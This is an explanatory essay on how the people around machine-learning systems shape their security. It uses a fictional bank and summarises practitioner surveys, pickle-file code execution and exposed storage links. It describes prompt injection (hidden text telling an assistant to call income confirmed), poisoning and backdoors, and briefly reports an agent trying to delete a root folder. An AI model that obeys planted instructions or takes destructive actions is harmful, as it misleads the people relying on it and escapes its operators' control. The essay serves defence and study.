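# How the people who build, run and use AI systems affect their security

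## Who builds and runs a machine-learning system, and what each can reach

Machine learning is a way of making software in which a program finds patterns in examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Banks use it to score loan applications, hospitals use it to read scans, and businesses of all kinds use it to draft text. The learning process produces a model. A machine-learning system consists of the model, its data, its supporting software and the people around it. Those people choose the data, hold the passwords, adjust the settings and act on the results. An attacker can often reach the system through one of them, and any of them can cause damage even when no attacker is involved.

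Security posture is how well an organisation's people, practices and technology together prevent, detect and recover from attacks on a system. NIST, the US standards agency, includes people alongside hardware, software and policies in its glossary entry for *security posture*, as resources that determine it. US federal law, as published by GovInfo, lists three properties to protect. Confidentiality means that only authorised people see or disclose information. Integrity means that nobody improperly changes or destroys it. Availability means that people can access and use it promptly and reliably. For a lender, leaked payslips are a failure of confidentiality, tampered repayment records are a failure of integrity, and an outage of the scoring system is a failure of availability.

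Nobody has a good way to measure the security posture of a machine-learning system. The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML), a research group that studies the security of these systems, argues in *No Security Meter for AI* (2026) that benchmarks cannot measure it, because a model that does well on security tasks may still be insecure. BIML recommends managing risk through good assurance processes. One place to start is identifying what each person who builds or runs the system can do.

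### One bank and nine components

A fictional bank makes the question concrete. It lends to households, and its model estimates from an application how likely the applicant is to repay. Five people matter:

- A labelling contractor reads old loan files and marks each one as repaid or defaulted.
- A data scientist picks the data, trains the model and tests it. She is a practitioner, the general word for anyone who builds a machine-learning system.
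- A platform engineer runs the storage and the servers, and hands out accounts and keys.
- An operator configures the live system, monitors it and decides when a new version goes in.
- A loan officer reads the score and grants or refuses the loan. He is a user of the system.

The bank also rents a language model from an outside vendor. This assistant summarises applicants' letters and payslips for the loan officer.

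In *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems*, McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues (2020) divide a generic system into nine components. They apply the scheme to Google's translation software, and it also fits the bank. The first component is raw data in the world, which for the bank includes application forms, repayment records and credit reports. During dataset assembly, the contractor adds labels and the data scientist cleans and encodes the files so that a program can learn from them. This produces separate datasets for training, tuning and testing. The learning algorithm works through the training set and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Evaluation then compares the model's predictions on the test loans with what really happened.

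The other four components are part of the system in use. The inputs are new applications, the model holds the weights, the inference algorithm is the software that runs the model on each application, and the outputs are the scores on the loan officer's screen.

McGraw and colleagues list 78 risks across these components, and many depend on who has access. About stored data they ask, "Who has access to the data pool, and why?" A person who influences how loans are split between the training and test sets can shape what the model learns and what the tests reveal. Hyperparameters, the settings that people fix before or after training, are another weak point. They think a hard-to-detect change to one would make an ideal attack for an insider. If someone changes the inference algorithm's settings after evaluation, the system behaves differently and the old test results no longer describe it.

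They rate data as a bigger security concern than the learning algorithm, because the model gets its behaviour directly from data and an attacker may reach a public source before learning starts. They group the places open to attack into data sources, engineering and deployment. The contractor works close to the data sources, the data scientist in engineering, and the operator and the loan officer in deployment. The platform engineer works in all three.

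The list of 78 is less reliable than the nine components. Shostack, in *Threat Model Thursday*, a blog series on published security analyses, found that the list's entries overlap and differ in kind: some are things attackers do, some are things that go wrong, and some are the effects of things going wrong. He thought the list more useful as an analysis than as a tool for doing one, which seems right. The ranking is also based on the authors' judgement rather than a count of incidents.

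### Attackers and well-meaning engineers

Of the ten risks that McGraw and colleagues consider most serious, some require a deliberate attacker, and the rest are intrinsic design flaws, which emerge "when engineers with good intentions screw things up". One such flaw is overfitting, where the model memorises its training examples and does badly on anything new. Another is careless encoding, where information irrelevant to the task gets into the data and the model relies on it.

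Suppose the bank's collections department rescanned the file of every borrower who defaulted, and an engineer left the scan dates in the dataset. The model learns to treat a recent scan as a sign of default. It does very well in testing, because the test loans carry the same dates, but then it marks down every new applicant, because every new application has just been scanned. No attacker caused this flaw, but a dishonest broker who works it out can backdate a client's documents to get an approval. McGraw and colleagues also point out that attackers can exploit design flaws.

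NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning excludes flaws that cause failures without an adversary. That is reasonable for a catalogue of attacks, but counting only attacks misses much of how people affect a system's security.

### What each person can reach

The nine-component diagram has no people in it, so Shukla, Wrenn and Pearlson (2020), in *Cybersecurity Management of AI/ML Applications*, adapted it and added a human component. This covers weaknesses among the people who design, use and manage the system, and those who manage its security. They worry about untrained staff, and about staff who follow recommendations blindly because they cannot tell a surprising but correct output from a manipulated one. Their cases are hypothetical and their conclusions are hypotheses, so the paper can help identify where problems might start, but it has no evidence on how often they do.

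ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, assigns duties to developers, who create or adapt a system; system operators, who deploy and maintain it; and data custodians, who control permissions and the integrity of the data. The other official roles are end-users and "affected entities". Developers, operators, custodians and end-users must all protect sensitive data from unauthorised access. These roles mostly describe organisations, and one organisation can hold several. The bank, for example, is both developer and system operator. The contractor fits none of the roles neatly, because it affects the integrity of the data but does not decide who may use it. Individual people are the better unit for working out who can reach what.

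| Person | Can read | Can change | Can approve | Could damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling contractor | The loan files it receives | Labels | Nothing | Confidentiality of those files; integrity of the model, through its labels |
| Data scientist | Training data, code, weights | Choice of data, encoding, training settings, the model | That a model has passed its tests | Confidentiality and integrity; availability, by deleting data or models |
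| Platform engineer | Almost everything in storage, including weights and keys | Permissions, servers, any stored file | Other people's access | All three |
| Operator | Live applications, scores, logs | Approval threshold, the assistant's instructions and permissions, which version runs | Release or withdrawal of a version | Integrity and availability; confidentiality, through logs and the assistant |
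| Loan officer | One applicant's file, score and summary at a time | Details he types in, the decision he records | The loan | Integrity of decisions; confidentiality of the files he opens |

A real bank might divide access differently, but the platform engineer, who may know nothing about machine learning, has the widest reach of the five. The contractor has the narrowest permissions but works at a stage where a small change affects everything done afterward. The loan officer also influences the next model. Applicants he refuses never get the chance to repay, so his decisions determine which repayment records exist when the data scientist trains it.

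An outsider who steals someone's password gains all the access listed in that person's row. The applicant has no row but controls what goes into the form, and McGraw and colleagues name a loan seeker as someone with a motive to manipulate a model's input.

The bank's own people can reach much less of the rented assistant. In January 2024, BIML followed its first analysis with one on large language models, in which it counted 81 risks. According to Farrow's interview with McGraw, 23 of them are inside a black box that the model's vendor controls, including risks from where the training data came from and how the vendor cleaned it. The bank's data scientist cannot inspect any of that, but her colleagues still decide which documents the assistant reads, what standing instructions it has and what it may do.

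### Five attacks and the access they need

- Data poisoning is changing training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants. The contractor could mark defaulted loans from one employer's staff as repaid, and the next model would favour applicants who work there.
- A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a chosen trigger. The bank's model might score everyone normally except applicants who give a certain invented job title, whom it always approves.
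- Model theft is obtaining a copy of a model, either by copying its weights or by sending it many queries and building an imitation from the answers. Whoever copies the weights can run the model, out of sight of the bank.
- Evasion is crafting an input so that a trained model gives a wrong output. An applicant who learns that the model dislikes one large debt might split it into five small ones.
- Prompt injection is hiding instructions in material that a language model reads, so that the model follows them. An applicant could add a line of white text to an employer's letter, telling the assistant to describe the income as confirmed.

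NIST sorts attacks by the property they violate and the access they require. Poisoning requires control of some of the training data, evasion requires control of an input, and imitating a model can require only permission to query it. A backdoor attack normally requires some control over both the training data and later inputs, which at the bank suggests two people, one who plants the trigger and one who applies for the loan. An attacker can also insert a backdoor through the source code. NIST places prompt injection under all three properties, since injected instructions can make a language model leak information, give wrong answers or stop working properly. Copying the weights out of storage is closer to ordinary computer crime, which NIST leaves to other taxonomies. The platform engineer could copy them without knowing any machine learning.

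### Four human causes

The table shows what a person could damage. They might do so through ignorance, error, pressure or intent. Ignorance is not knowing that a choice carries a risk, and researchers have surveyed practitioners to find out how much they know. Error is doing something other than what one meant to do. Pressure is knowingly taking a risk because a deadline or a manager makes the safe course difficult. Intent is doing something unauthorised on purpose, and a person with legitimate access who does this is an insider. O'Reilly's *Security for Machine Learning* lists insider manipulation of data or software first among its threats.

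The causes can be hard to tell apart from the outside, as a case at Microsoft shows. The company's AI researchers offered image-recognition models for public download through a link to cloud storage. The cloud-security company Wiz reports in *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* that the link opened the entire storage account. The account held 38 terabytes of private data, including backups of two employees' computers with passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages. The link also gave full control instead of read-only access, so a stranger could have deleted or overwritten files. The models were in a file format that can run code when loaded, so an attacker could have planted malicious code in them and waited for outside researchers to download it. Wiz reports no case of anyone doing this.

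A single link thus put all three security properties at risk. It was also hard for colleagues to notice. The user's own browser generates this kind of link, so an administrator has no record of it and the account still looks private.

Microsoft (2023) attributes the exposure to an employee who shared a web address containing an "overly-permissive" access token. Wiz calls the token misconfigured. Either description could fit ignorance or error. According to Wiz, the link went public in July 2020 and was due to expire on 5 October 2021. On 6 October somebody extended it to 2051, and it stayed open until Microsoft revoked it in June 2023, two days after Wiz reported it. Whoever extended the link had a second chance to look at its settings. That makes an accidental slip a little less likely, and a wish to keep the downloads working a little more likely, but this is a guess.

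The same folder could be exposed at the bank. The data scientist has to send ten thousand loan files to the contractor, and they sit in a storage account that also holds the training set and the live model's weights. She creates a link that opens the whole account for editing and never expires. She may not know that a link can carry permission to edit, which is ignorance, or she may know and tick the wrong box at the end of a long day, which is error. She may be under pressure, because the proper route is a request to the platform engineer that takes two weeks, and the contractor's staff start tomorrow. Or she may want the weights for a rival lender and be using the link to the contractor as cover.

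The shared folder looks the same whatever the data scientist's reason for sharing it, and one person's honest mistake can help another do deliberate harm. A contractor's employee who receives the link in good faith can later use it to alter the training set. Teaching the data scientist about links would help if she did not know about them, but it would do little about the two-week wait. A read-only link that opens one folder and expires after a week would limit the damage whatever her reason for sharing it. Such a link would help least against theft, because she can already read the weights without one.

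## What builders know about attacks and whose job they think defence is

The bank's data scientist might have shared that folder because she did not know what the link allowed. Many people would recommend training. They usually argue that practitioners do not build defences because they do not know how attackers can exploit a machine-learning system, and that practitioners who are taught this will build them.

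Researchers have been asking practitioners about attacks for several years, and have shown fairly well that many do not know about them. They have much less evidence that this ignorance is why defences are missing, or that training practitioners would lead them to add defences.

### What practitioners knew before language models spread

The early studies deal with attacks such as poisoning, evasion and model theft, a field called adversarial machine learning. Participants answered before most companies had assistants like the bank's, so the numbers are historical and don't describe practitioners today.

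Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security at each of 28 organisations. In some smaller firms one person did both jobs. Only five organisations said they had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their models, though the paper's introduction gives the figure as 25 of 28. Most of the organisations worked in fields where security matters, such as finance and health care, and all of them knew the standard process for building secure software. But they had more familiar attacks to deal with. One security analyst named targeted phishing and malware as the top threats and said that attacks on models looked "futuristic".

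Ten respondents chose poisoning when asked which single attack would hurt them most. Nobody chose an attack through the software supply chain, such as an unsafe model file. Each could choose only one attack, so they may still have worried about this kind.

A year later, Boenisch, Battis and colleagues (2021) surveyed individuals for *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems*. They described four attacks to 83 practitioners and asked whether they knew them. About a quarter (24%) had never heard of any. Two thirds said securing models was important or very important, but they knew no more about the subject than the rest. People with higher degrees didn't know more either. Those who had worked with machine learning for longer tended to know more, though the correlation was modest (0.36). Just 30% had learned about the subject at university, and most had picked it up on the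 job or taught themselves. The researchers invited people to a survey about security awareness and did not pay them, so people interested in security were probably more likely to finish it, and practitioners in general may have known less.

Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022) interviewed 15 people at European start-ups for *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*. Each drew the steps of a real project and then marked where an attacker might get in. Many did not separate attacks on the model from ordinary computer security. One started with evasion and ended up talking about access keys. Another, asked about backdoors, thought of a malicious code library rather than behaviour hidden in the model. The interviewees also described whole workflows, often with several models in a chain, whereas most academic papers study one model on its own.

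The practitioners were not obviously the confused ones. A malicious library can damage a model, and someone who has stolen the platform engineer's key doesn't need a cleverly altered input. Confusing conventional attacks with attacks made through a model's inputs does harm when it leads people to trust a defence that doesn't cover the attack. One interviewee in a later study, whose company let customers query its models over the internet, thought evasion was possible only for someone who had broken into the company's servers. In fact, a customer can attempt it just by sending inputs.

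*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), the largest of the early studies, surveyed 139 practitioners with an anonymous questionnaire. Of these, 82% said they knew machine learning, 34.5% security and 28.7% the security of machine learning. The last group worried more about attacks and reported more safeguards at their organisations. This is the best support for training in the early studies, but it is only a correlation between self-reports. An organisation that feels threatened may both hire people who know about attacks and spend money on safeguards.

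Worry about an attack is also a poor sign that someone understands it. Grosse and colleagues' questionnaire included an invented attack in which a pattern in the training data would delete the model after training. Participants rated it as less relevant than the real attacks, but some still reported high concern about it.

### Practitioners who knew and still did not defend

In *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) found that most practitioners who knew of attacks on AI systems had not defended against them, which suggests that ignorance is not the main obstacle. They interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers for about 80 minutes each, having recruited them through a freelancing site without mentioning security. Nearly half did not know of adversarial machine learning. Only one of the 21 had put a defence in place, so roughly ten had some idea of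 the attacks and had done nothing about them.

Some of those ten had wrong or incomplete ideas, and better teaching would have helped them. But many of the problems the interviewees described had nothing to do with knowledge. Deadlines were short, experts were expensive, and nobody knew of a ready-made tool to install. Some defences make a model less accurate, and an interviewee who worked on financial forecasts said the client would not accept that, because lower accuracy meant lost money. The people who collected data, those who trained models and the security staff often had little contact with each other, and one interviewee said of the security team that "we live in two different sets of worlds".

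Even an excellent course on poisoning might not give the bank's data scientist the means to deal with it. She would learn that someone at the labelling contractor could mark defaulted loans as repaid. But she has no budget to pay a second person to relabel a sample of the files as a check, and the contractor does not tell her who labelled each file. If she throws out the suspicious files, her model may score slightly worse on the test her manager uses to judge it.

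She may also decide, quite sincerely, that it is not her problem.

### Everyone's colleague is responsible

Practitioners in all of these interviews tended to see security as someone else's responsibility. Some organisations that rented machine-learning services told Siva Kumar and colleagues that they expected the provider to make the services robust. Security analysts assumed that big companies had already tested their free software libraries against attacks on models, as they might for ordinary software. In the survey by Boenisch and colleagues, one practitioner relied on cloud services to train models and store data, and hoped that "their default security support is enough". At some companies, large and small, nobody was responsible for the models' security. Four of the 15 people Bieringer and colleagues interviewed placed responsibility for attacks on the model outside their own team,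 for example with the client.

Some of the people Mink and colleagues interviewed thought defence was someone else's job, and named the security programmers, the web developers, the IT department or the owner of the company. "It's not my problem, actually," said one. Others did more than they were asked, including one who removed private information from a dataset on their own initiative. So a company that assigns the job to nobody can still get some protection, depending on who works there.

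Most of these answers have some merit. A cloud provider can protect the bank's stored files, but it cannot tell whether a loan marked as repaid really was. The platform engineer can stop strangers from editing the labels, but not the contractor, whose job is to edit them. The data scientist is best placed to notice odd labels, but she did not choose the contractor and cannot change its contract. Poisoning crosses all of these areas of responsibility. Mink and colleagues point out that it enters during data collection, that somebody has to stop it then or during training, and that the damage appears only once the model is in use.

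For that reason, the bank would probably gain more from making one person responsible for the labels, with a budget and the authority to delay a release, than from giving everyone a course. None of these researchers tested that. It is inferred from what practitioners say has stopped them, and people are sometimes wrong about why they failed to do something.

### When ignoring an attack is reasonable

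Many practitioners had thought about these attacks and disagreed with the training argument's assumption that they should defend against them. The most common reason they gave Grosse and colleagues for dismissing poisoning was that no outsider could reach the training data. One participant's data, for example, came from clinical studies that the organisation ran itself. Others could not see what an attacker would gain. About half of the participants thought an attack in the next 12 months unlikely or very unlikely, and 17% thought it likely.

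The limits of existing defences also support their view. Mink and colleagues explain that researchers have broken many proposed defences by designing attacks specifically against them. Defences that come with mathematical guarantees often lower accuracy or need a larger model. A small company with a sales forecast that only its own managers see could reasonably spend its money on better passwords instead.

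But some of these attacks have happened, and Mink and colleagues list several. Attackers poisoned the malware detection of VirusTotal, a service that checks suspicious files, so that it mistook harmless files for malware. Others fooled facial recognition at the financial company Ant Group and posed as their victims. Twitter users taught Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, to post discriminatory messages. One person whom Bieringer and colleagues interviewed had seen "common criminals doing semi-automated fraud using gaps in the AI", and thought the criminals had probably never heard of adversarial machine learning.

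It is much harder to say how often attacks happen. In the questionnaire by Grosse and colleagues, 17.3% of respondents had seen someone or something circumvent one of their AI systems. Only five described an attack on machine learning, of which three were evasion and two were poisoning. Two of the evasion cases involved self-driving vehicles that had misread images, and the people who reported them doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. Many of the other answers were too vague to classify, or described stolen data or ordinary attacks such as the theft of computing power.

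So either attacks on models were rarer than ordinary attacks, or people noticed them less. The second possibility deserves some weight, because none of the 21 practitioners in Mink and colleagues' study monitored models for attacks. One interviewee in the study by Bieringer and colleagues dismissed poisoning through user uploads because the company had "not observed that much yet". Not observing attacks is decent evidence that they are rare only if somebody is looking for them.

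The claim that no outsider can reach the data also doesn't rule out poisoning by a bank's own contractors. In one of the two poisoning cases, staff who labelled training data at a partner company felt threatened by automation and either stalled or sabotaged the work.

Whether it is reasonable to ignore an attack therefore depends on who can reach the system and what they would gain. It is probably reasonable for the sales forecast, but not for the bank's lending model, since every applicant supplies an input and has a direct interest in the output. Ignoring attacks without first checking either seems hard to defend, and in many of these organisations nobody was responsible for checking.

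### People who build with language models

Language models weaken the argument that attacks are too academic to matter. Someone applying to a bank can hide an instruction to the model in an employer's letter without any mathematics or access to the bank's computers. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026) cites Microsoft's Security Response Center as saying that prompt injection through outside material is among the most common techniques in real incidents. This report is second-hand and includes no count, but it comes from a team that handles incidents.

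Many companies now build agents, which are models that use tools to act, such as by running code, browsing or sending email. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers who build agents. All 35 had already worked on reducing their products' risks, and IBM had an AI ethics board, so they were probably better informed than most developers.

They knew a good deal about the risks. Fourteen talked about agents leaking personal or confidential information, and ten about harm to the tools and data that an agent can reach. One developer's agent handled bank transactions and needed protection from prompt injection at "every step". Another had heard from the company's cybersecurity team after an agent tried to find and delete the root folder, which contains everything else on a machine.

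Yet these well-informed developers described much the same obstacles as the freelancers three years earlier. Twenty-two mentioned the engineering work that safeguards require, and nine mentioned time pressure. Fifteen described taking limited responsibility for risks that came from other teams' components or that they saw as outside their role. One left regulatory concerns to the organisation, saying "I'm the tech guy". Another relied on a different team's tool that had a security flaw, and fixing it was "not a priority for them". The counts include only developers who raised a subject in an hour's conversation, so the true numbers could be higher, and one company cannot represent the whole industry.

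Lee and colleagues also found a newer version of the trade-off with accuracy. Twelve developers described safeguards that reduced performance. An agent is useful because it can do many things, and the most direct way to make it safer is to let it do fewer. For example, removing an agent's ability to send email removes a risk, but also a feature that customers may be paying for.

Some practitioners also still lack knowledge. Nine of the 35 said that agents were too new for their organisations to have established practices or expertise, and one complained of "zero resources available". *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study of developers who use AI coding assistants, found that some of those without formal guidance invented their own safeguards. They limited the assistant's permissions, reviewed its changes one at a time, or asked it about remaining security problems once the code worked.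 Less experienced developers mostly had no such habits. This fits the link between experience and awareness in the survey by Boenisch and colleagues, and suggests that beginners depend most on whatever their employer sets up for them.

### Whether training changes what people do

Teaching people about attacks could still be worthwhile if it changed how they work. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports that professionals with education or experience in cybersecurity were more concerned about attacks on machine learning, while a background in machine learning made no clear difference. If this finding holds up, it would be a reason to teach data scientists security instead of more machine learning.

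This is very weak evidence. The survey had only 12 people. The researchers ran six statistical tests, and a standard correction for that many would leave only the link with education in privacy. They also may not have measured concern at all. The results section says the answers come from question 13, which in the appendix asks whether machine learning is "essential in today's computer ecosystem". This may be a numbering error, but if it isn't, the result has nothing to do with worry about attacks.

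The same researchers tried two hacking exercises on 15 student volunteers, most of whom specialised in information security. In the first, the students fed sentences to a program until it could sort six kinds of product with confidence, and 12 of them succeeded. In the second, the only one that involved an attack, they had to poison the training data of a bakery's chatbot so that it would mistake one cookie for something else. Nobody managed this in the 15 minutes allowed. Afterwards, more students rejected the idea that machine learning and security are unrelated, and they were more positive about learning machine learning this way. Some opinions therefore changed within an hour, but the volunteers already liked the subject, and Kakkad and colleagues did not test whether anyone went on to build a safer system.

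Few companies seem to have trained their staff about attacks on models. The people Mink and colleagues interviewed had taken company courses on passwords and phishing, but none recalled one about attacks on models. The three who had come across these attacks at university could each name a threat, but none could describe a defence in concrete terms. A course focused on defences might do better.

There is more evidence on security in general. Boenisch and colleagues summarise experiments by Naiakshina and colleagues, who gave programming tasks to computer science students. The students used security measures significantly more only when the task explicitly asked for them, and students who knew about secure practices did not always write secure code. This suggests that the bank could help with little effort by writing the security requirement into the data scientist's assignment. Students doing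 an exercise have no budget or impatient manager, though, so the effect might be smaller at work.

Most large trials of workplace security training have been about phishing. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, sent ten simulated phishing campaigns over eight months to more than 19,500 employees of a large healthcare organisation. Employees who had recently completed the annual security course were no less likely to fall for the messages. Others were shown a lesson when they clicked, which on average reduced their later failure rate by only about two percentage points. Many spent almost no time on the lesson. The result is discouraging for annual courses, but it does not transfer directly to AI practitioners, because an employee has seconds to spot a disguised message among dozens of real ones, while a data scientist may take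 a week to choose a dataset.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, which ask for permission before some actions, such as running a command or reading a file. Nearly three quarters of the developers knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents. Among them, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents.

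Learning about incidents probably does not make people careless. A developer who approves everything may run into more trouble, and so have more to report. But the result still counts against the idea that awareness is enough. Wu and colleagues also found that more worried developers were somewhat more likely to take certain privacy precautions, such as removing sensitive details before giving text to an agent, but no more likely to use safeguards such as limits on the agent's access. Perhaps that is because deleting a name takes a moment, while restricting an agent slows all later work with it.

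Overall, the evidence favours training people for their specific jobs and giving them the time and authority to act on what they learn. It gives little reason to expect much from a general awareness course.

### What European and British rules ask of staff

Article 4 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025. As adopted, it requires organisations that provide or use AI systems to take measures to ensure, as far as they can, that their staff and others who operate or use the systems on their behalf have "a sufficient level of AI literacy". Organisations must take account of what those people already know and where they will use the system. The Act defines literacy broadly, as the skills and understanding to use AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. This definition would cover attacks, but the article does not mention them, and it sets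 no syllabus or test. It is separate from the Act's rules on human oversight.

At a bank in the EU, the article as adopted would clearly cover the operator and the loan officer. It may not cover the labelling contractor, who helps build the model but does not operate or use it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing the duty on companies with a duty on itself and the member states to encourage AI literacy. A company should check the current wording before relying on the original.

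The British government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, published in January 2025, addresses the subject much more directly. Its first principle is to raise awareness of threats to AI security, and it calls for organisations to include AI in their security training, keep that training up to date and fit it to each person's role. ETSI based its European standard on the code. For the bank, following it would mean teaching the data scientist about poisoned labels and the platform engineer about who can copy the weights, rather than giving both the same hour-long phishing course on passwords and suspicious emails.

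## Workflow choices that expose or protect a system

Workflow choices are routine decisions about tools, data or storage that change what an attacker can do. Staff take a security course perhaps once a year, but the bank's data scientist decides several times a week how to save a model, where to keep a password and what software to install. She probably doesn't think of these as security decisions, and she makes most of them out of habit or by accepting the default, the setting that applies when nobody picks another.

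A strict default can break work that people already depend on, and then they switch it off, so good defaults do not necessarily matter more than careful people. Researchers have measured how people behaved after a safer format for model files became available.

### How loading a model can run code

Suppose the data scientist downloads a model from Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, to sort applicants' letters by topic. A model is mostly a very long list of numbers, but opening one can be riskier than opening a photograph, depending on the file format.

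Pickle is the built-in way to save things in Python, the programming language that most practitioners use. It can save almost anything in a Python program, from a short list to a whole model with its settings. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and the computer carries them out when someone loads the file. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PICKLEBALL*, describe how this works. Slightly simplified, the steps are:

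1. An instruction names a function from some Python library, and the loader fetches that function.
2. Further instructions supply the function's inputs, such as a file name or some numbers.
3. Another instruction runs the function on those inputs and keeps the result.
4. When the instructions end, the loader hands back the finished object.

A harmless model file uses these steps to rebuild its arrays of numbers. But whoever writes the file chooses the function, and an attacker can choose one that passes commands to the operating system. The attacker's command then runs at step 3, with all the permissions of the person who loaded the file. Testing the model afterwards doesn't protect against this, because the command has already run and the model may work normally. Researchers have found pickle files on Hugging Face that stole passwords or gave an outsider control of the machine.

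Hugging Face released an alternative called SafeTensors in September 2022. *CryptoTensors* (2025) explains that a SafeTensors file begins with a header listing the location of each array of weights, followed by the weights. The format has no instruction for fetching or running a function, so a program that reads the file has nothing to execute. The weights can still be bad, for example because someone poisoned the model, and the program that reads them can still have bugs.

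SafeTensors can do this because its files hold a model's weights but not the code that arranges them into a working model. That code comes from a well-known library if the model's design is common, but if the design is unusual, it may come from the same stranger who supplied the weights.

A third option is to keep pickle and restrict the loader. PyTorch, a popular library for building models, has a "weights-only" loader that allows a pickle file to use only a short list of approved functions and types. This became the default in version 2.6. mikaylagawarecki explained in *BC-Breaking Change*, a notice on PyTorch's developer forum, that ordinary files of weights would load as before, but files containing an entire model object would fail. Files with certain other contents would fail until the user approved each unfamiliar type by name. The user could also restore the old behaviour by setting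 one option to "False".

The bank's lending model works on tables of figures, and people often build such models with other libraries. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) compared the formats that five libraries recommend. The traditional method in scikit-learn is pickle or a close relative. XGBoost can save a model as structured text with no executable code, but that file leaves out some training settings, and XGBoost's developers suggest pickle for anyone who wants to save everything together. So even if the bank runs its live scoring without pickle, the data scientist could bring pickle back later by saving her work in a form that lets her resume training.

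### Why people still use pickle

Programmers have known since at least 2011 that loading a stranger's pickle file is dangerous. Kellas and colleagues examined Hugging Face at ten points between January 2023 and March 2025 to see whether the safer format had replaced pickle. They included only repositories (the folders in which people publish models) with at least 1,000 downloads a month, which numbered 2,296 at the first point and 16,661 at the last.

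In March 2025, 44.9% of these repositories still contained a pickle model. Together they had more than 2.1 billion downloads a month, up from about 500 million at the start, according to *PickleFuzzer* (2026). That total overstates the risk, because about 1.7 billion of the downloads were from repositories that also offered a SafeTensors version, and the study could not tell which version people loaded. Repositories with pickle and no SafeTensors copy had over 400 million downloads. The number of popular repositories also grew sevenfold, so some of the rise reflects more people using more models.

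A later count in *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) is more encouraging, with pickle models in 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. Kellas and colleagues' figure of 44.9% included older repositories, so the difference doesn't measure a fall in overall pickle use. The lower figure does suggest that people who publish new models mostly choose other formats, while the old pickle files stay online and in use. Qin and colleagues still found recent pickle models from some large publishers, including OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, and the most popular had 7.2 million downloads a month.

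Kellas and colleagues give several reasons why people still use pickle. PyTorch users are familiar with it, and it can save unusual objects that SafeTensors cannot. Converting a model sometimes causes compatibility problems. Publishers who convert often keep the pickle file for people whose programs expect it. Even when a company releases a language model in SafeTensors, others adapt it and publish their versions with an extra pickle file that records their training settings.

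Libraries can also undo the protection without the user noticing. One Hugging Face model, with over a million downloads, finds names of people and places in English text. Users who follow its instructions load it through a library called flair. The model needs functions that PyTorch's restricted loader does not allow, so flair turns the restriction off. These users are then unprotected, even though they never changed PyTorch's safe default themselves.

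She could rely on a scanner, a program that inspects a file for suspicious functions before anyone loads it. Hugging Face's scanner flagged the flair model. Kellas and colleagues then checked the file's operations by hand, read the library's source code and concluded that the model was harmless. Few users will do that for every download. False alarms are common. In a test by Qin and colleagues, the scanner that Hugging Face uses flagged 177 of 706 harmless models. Scanners also miss malicious files. Kellas and colleagues tried two other scanners on 84 of them, and one missed 9 while the other missed 40.

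### Passwords in notebooks

A notebook is a document where a data scientist can write code, run it a piece at a time and see the results underneath. Notebooks are useful for experiments, but they are an unsafe place to keep passwords. The bank's data scientist needs her notebook to connect to the loan database, so she pastes the password into the first line, intending to remove it later. She shares the notebook with two colleagues, who copy it for their own projects. Anyone who can open any of the copies can now use the password to get into the database.

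Hawkins works on an IBM team that attacks clients' systems, with their permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do. In one scenario in Hawkins's *Becoming the trainer*, testers who had taken over a data scientist's account found a plain-text password in a notebook. The password gave them access to the server where the company kept its trained models, which they could then download. In another scenario, they reached the machine that trained the models. Such machines often hold passwords for other systems, because training programs need to fetch data and store results without anyone typing a password each time.

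These were tests, and Hawkins doesn't say how many clients had the problem. But they show why a notebook password can be more valuable than it looks. The notebook, the training machine and the model store are connected so that work can pass between them automatically, and one password may lead to the next.

Sharing a password also makes it harder to trace and control access. If five people use the same database account, the log records the account but not the person, so the bank can't easily tell which of them copied the loan files. It also can't remove one person's access without interrupting the other four.

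It is safer for the training platform to give each notebook a temporary key under the name of the person using it. The data scientist never sees the key, so she has nothing to paste. Setting this up takes the platform engineer some work, but the data scientist then has little reason to avoid it, because it is quicker than looking up a password.

### Storage links that open too much

Microsoft's 38-terabyte exposure, described earlier, also began with a routine step, when researchers posted a link on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Microsoft regularly searches its public code for exposed keys and links, and it reports that its systems had detected this one. But the finding was wrongly marked as a false positive, and the link stayed open until Wiz reported it. Microsoft says that no customer data was exposed, and that it has since fixed the fault and widened the search to catch any link of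 this type with excessive permissions or a distant expiry date.

Microsoft also says that the link feature had no vulnerability and that users need to create and handle such links properly. The feature worked as designed, but the design made user error easy by letting one link give access to a whole account for decades, so the problem was partly in the product. Microsoft has said it is making the feature harder to misuse.

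The official advice is now to give each link the smallest possible scope, set it to expire within an hour, and tie it to a stored policy so that an administrator can cancel it without replacing the key to the whole account.

Links that expire after an hour would be fine for sending loan files to the bank's contractor, who could ask for a new one when needed. The same limit makes no sense for a model that strangers should be able to download for years. I doubt researchers would renew a public link every hour, and they would probably look for a way around the rule. A separate storage account that holds only public files seems a better default. Somebody could still create a link that grants too much access, and strangers might tamper with the public files, but the link would not reveal anyone's messages or passwords.

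### Packages that nobody checked

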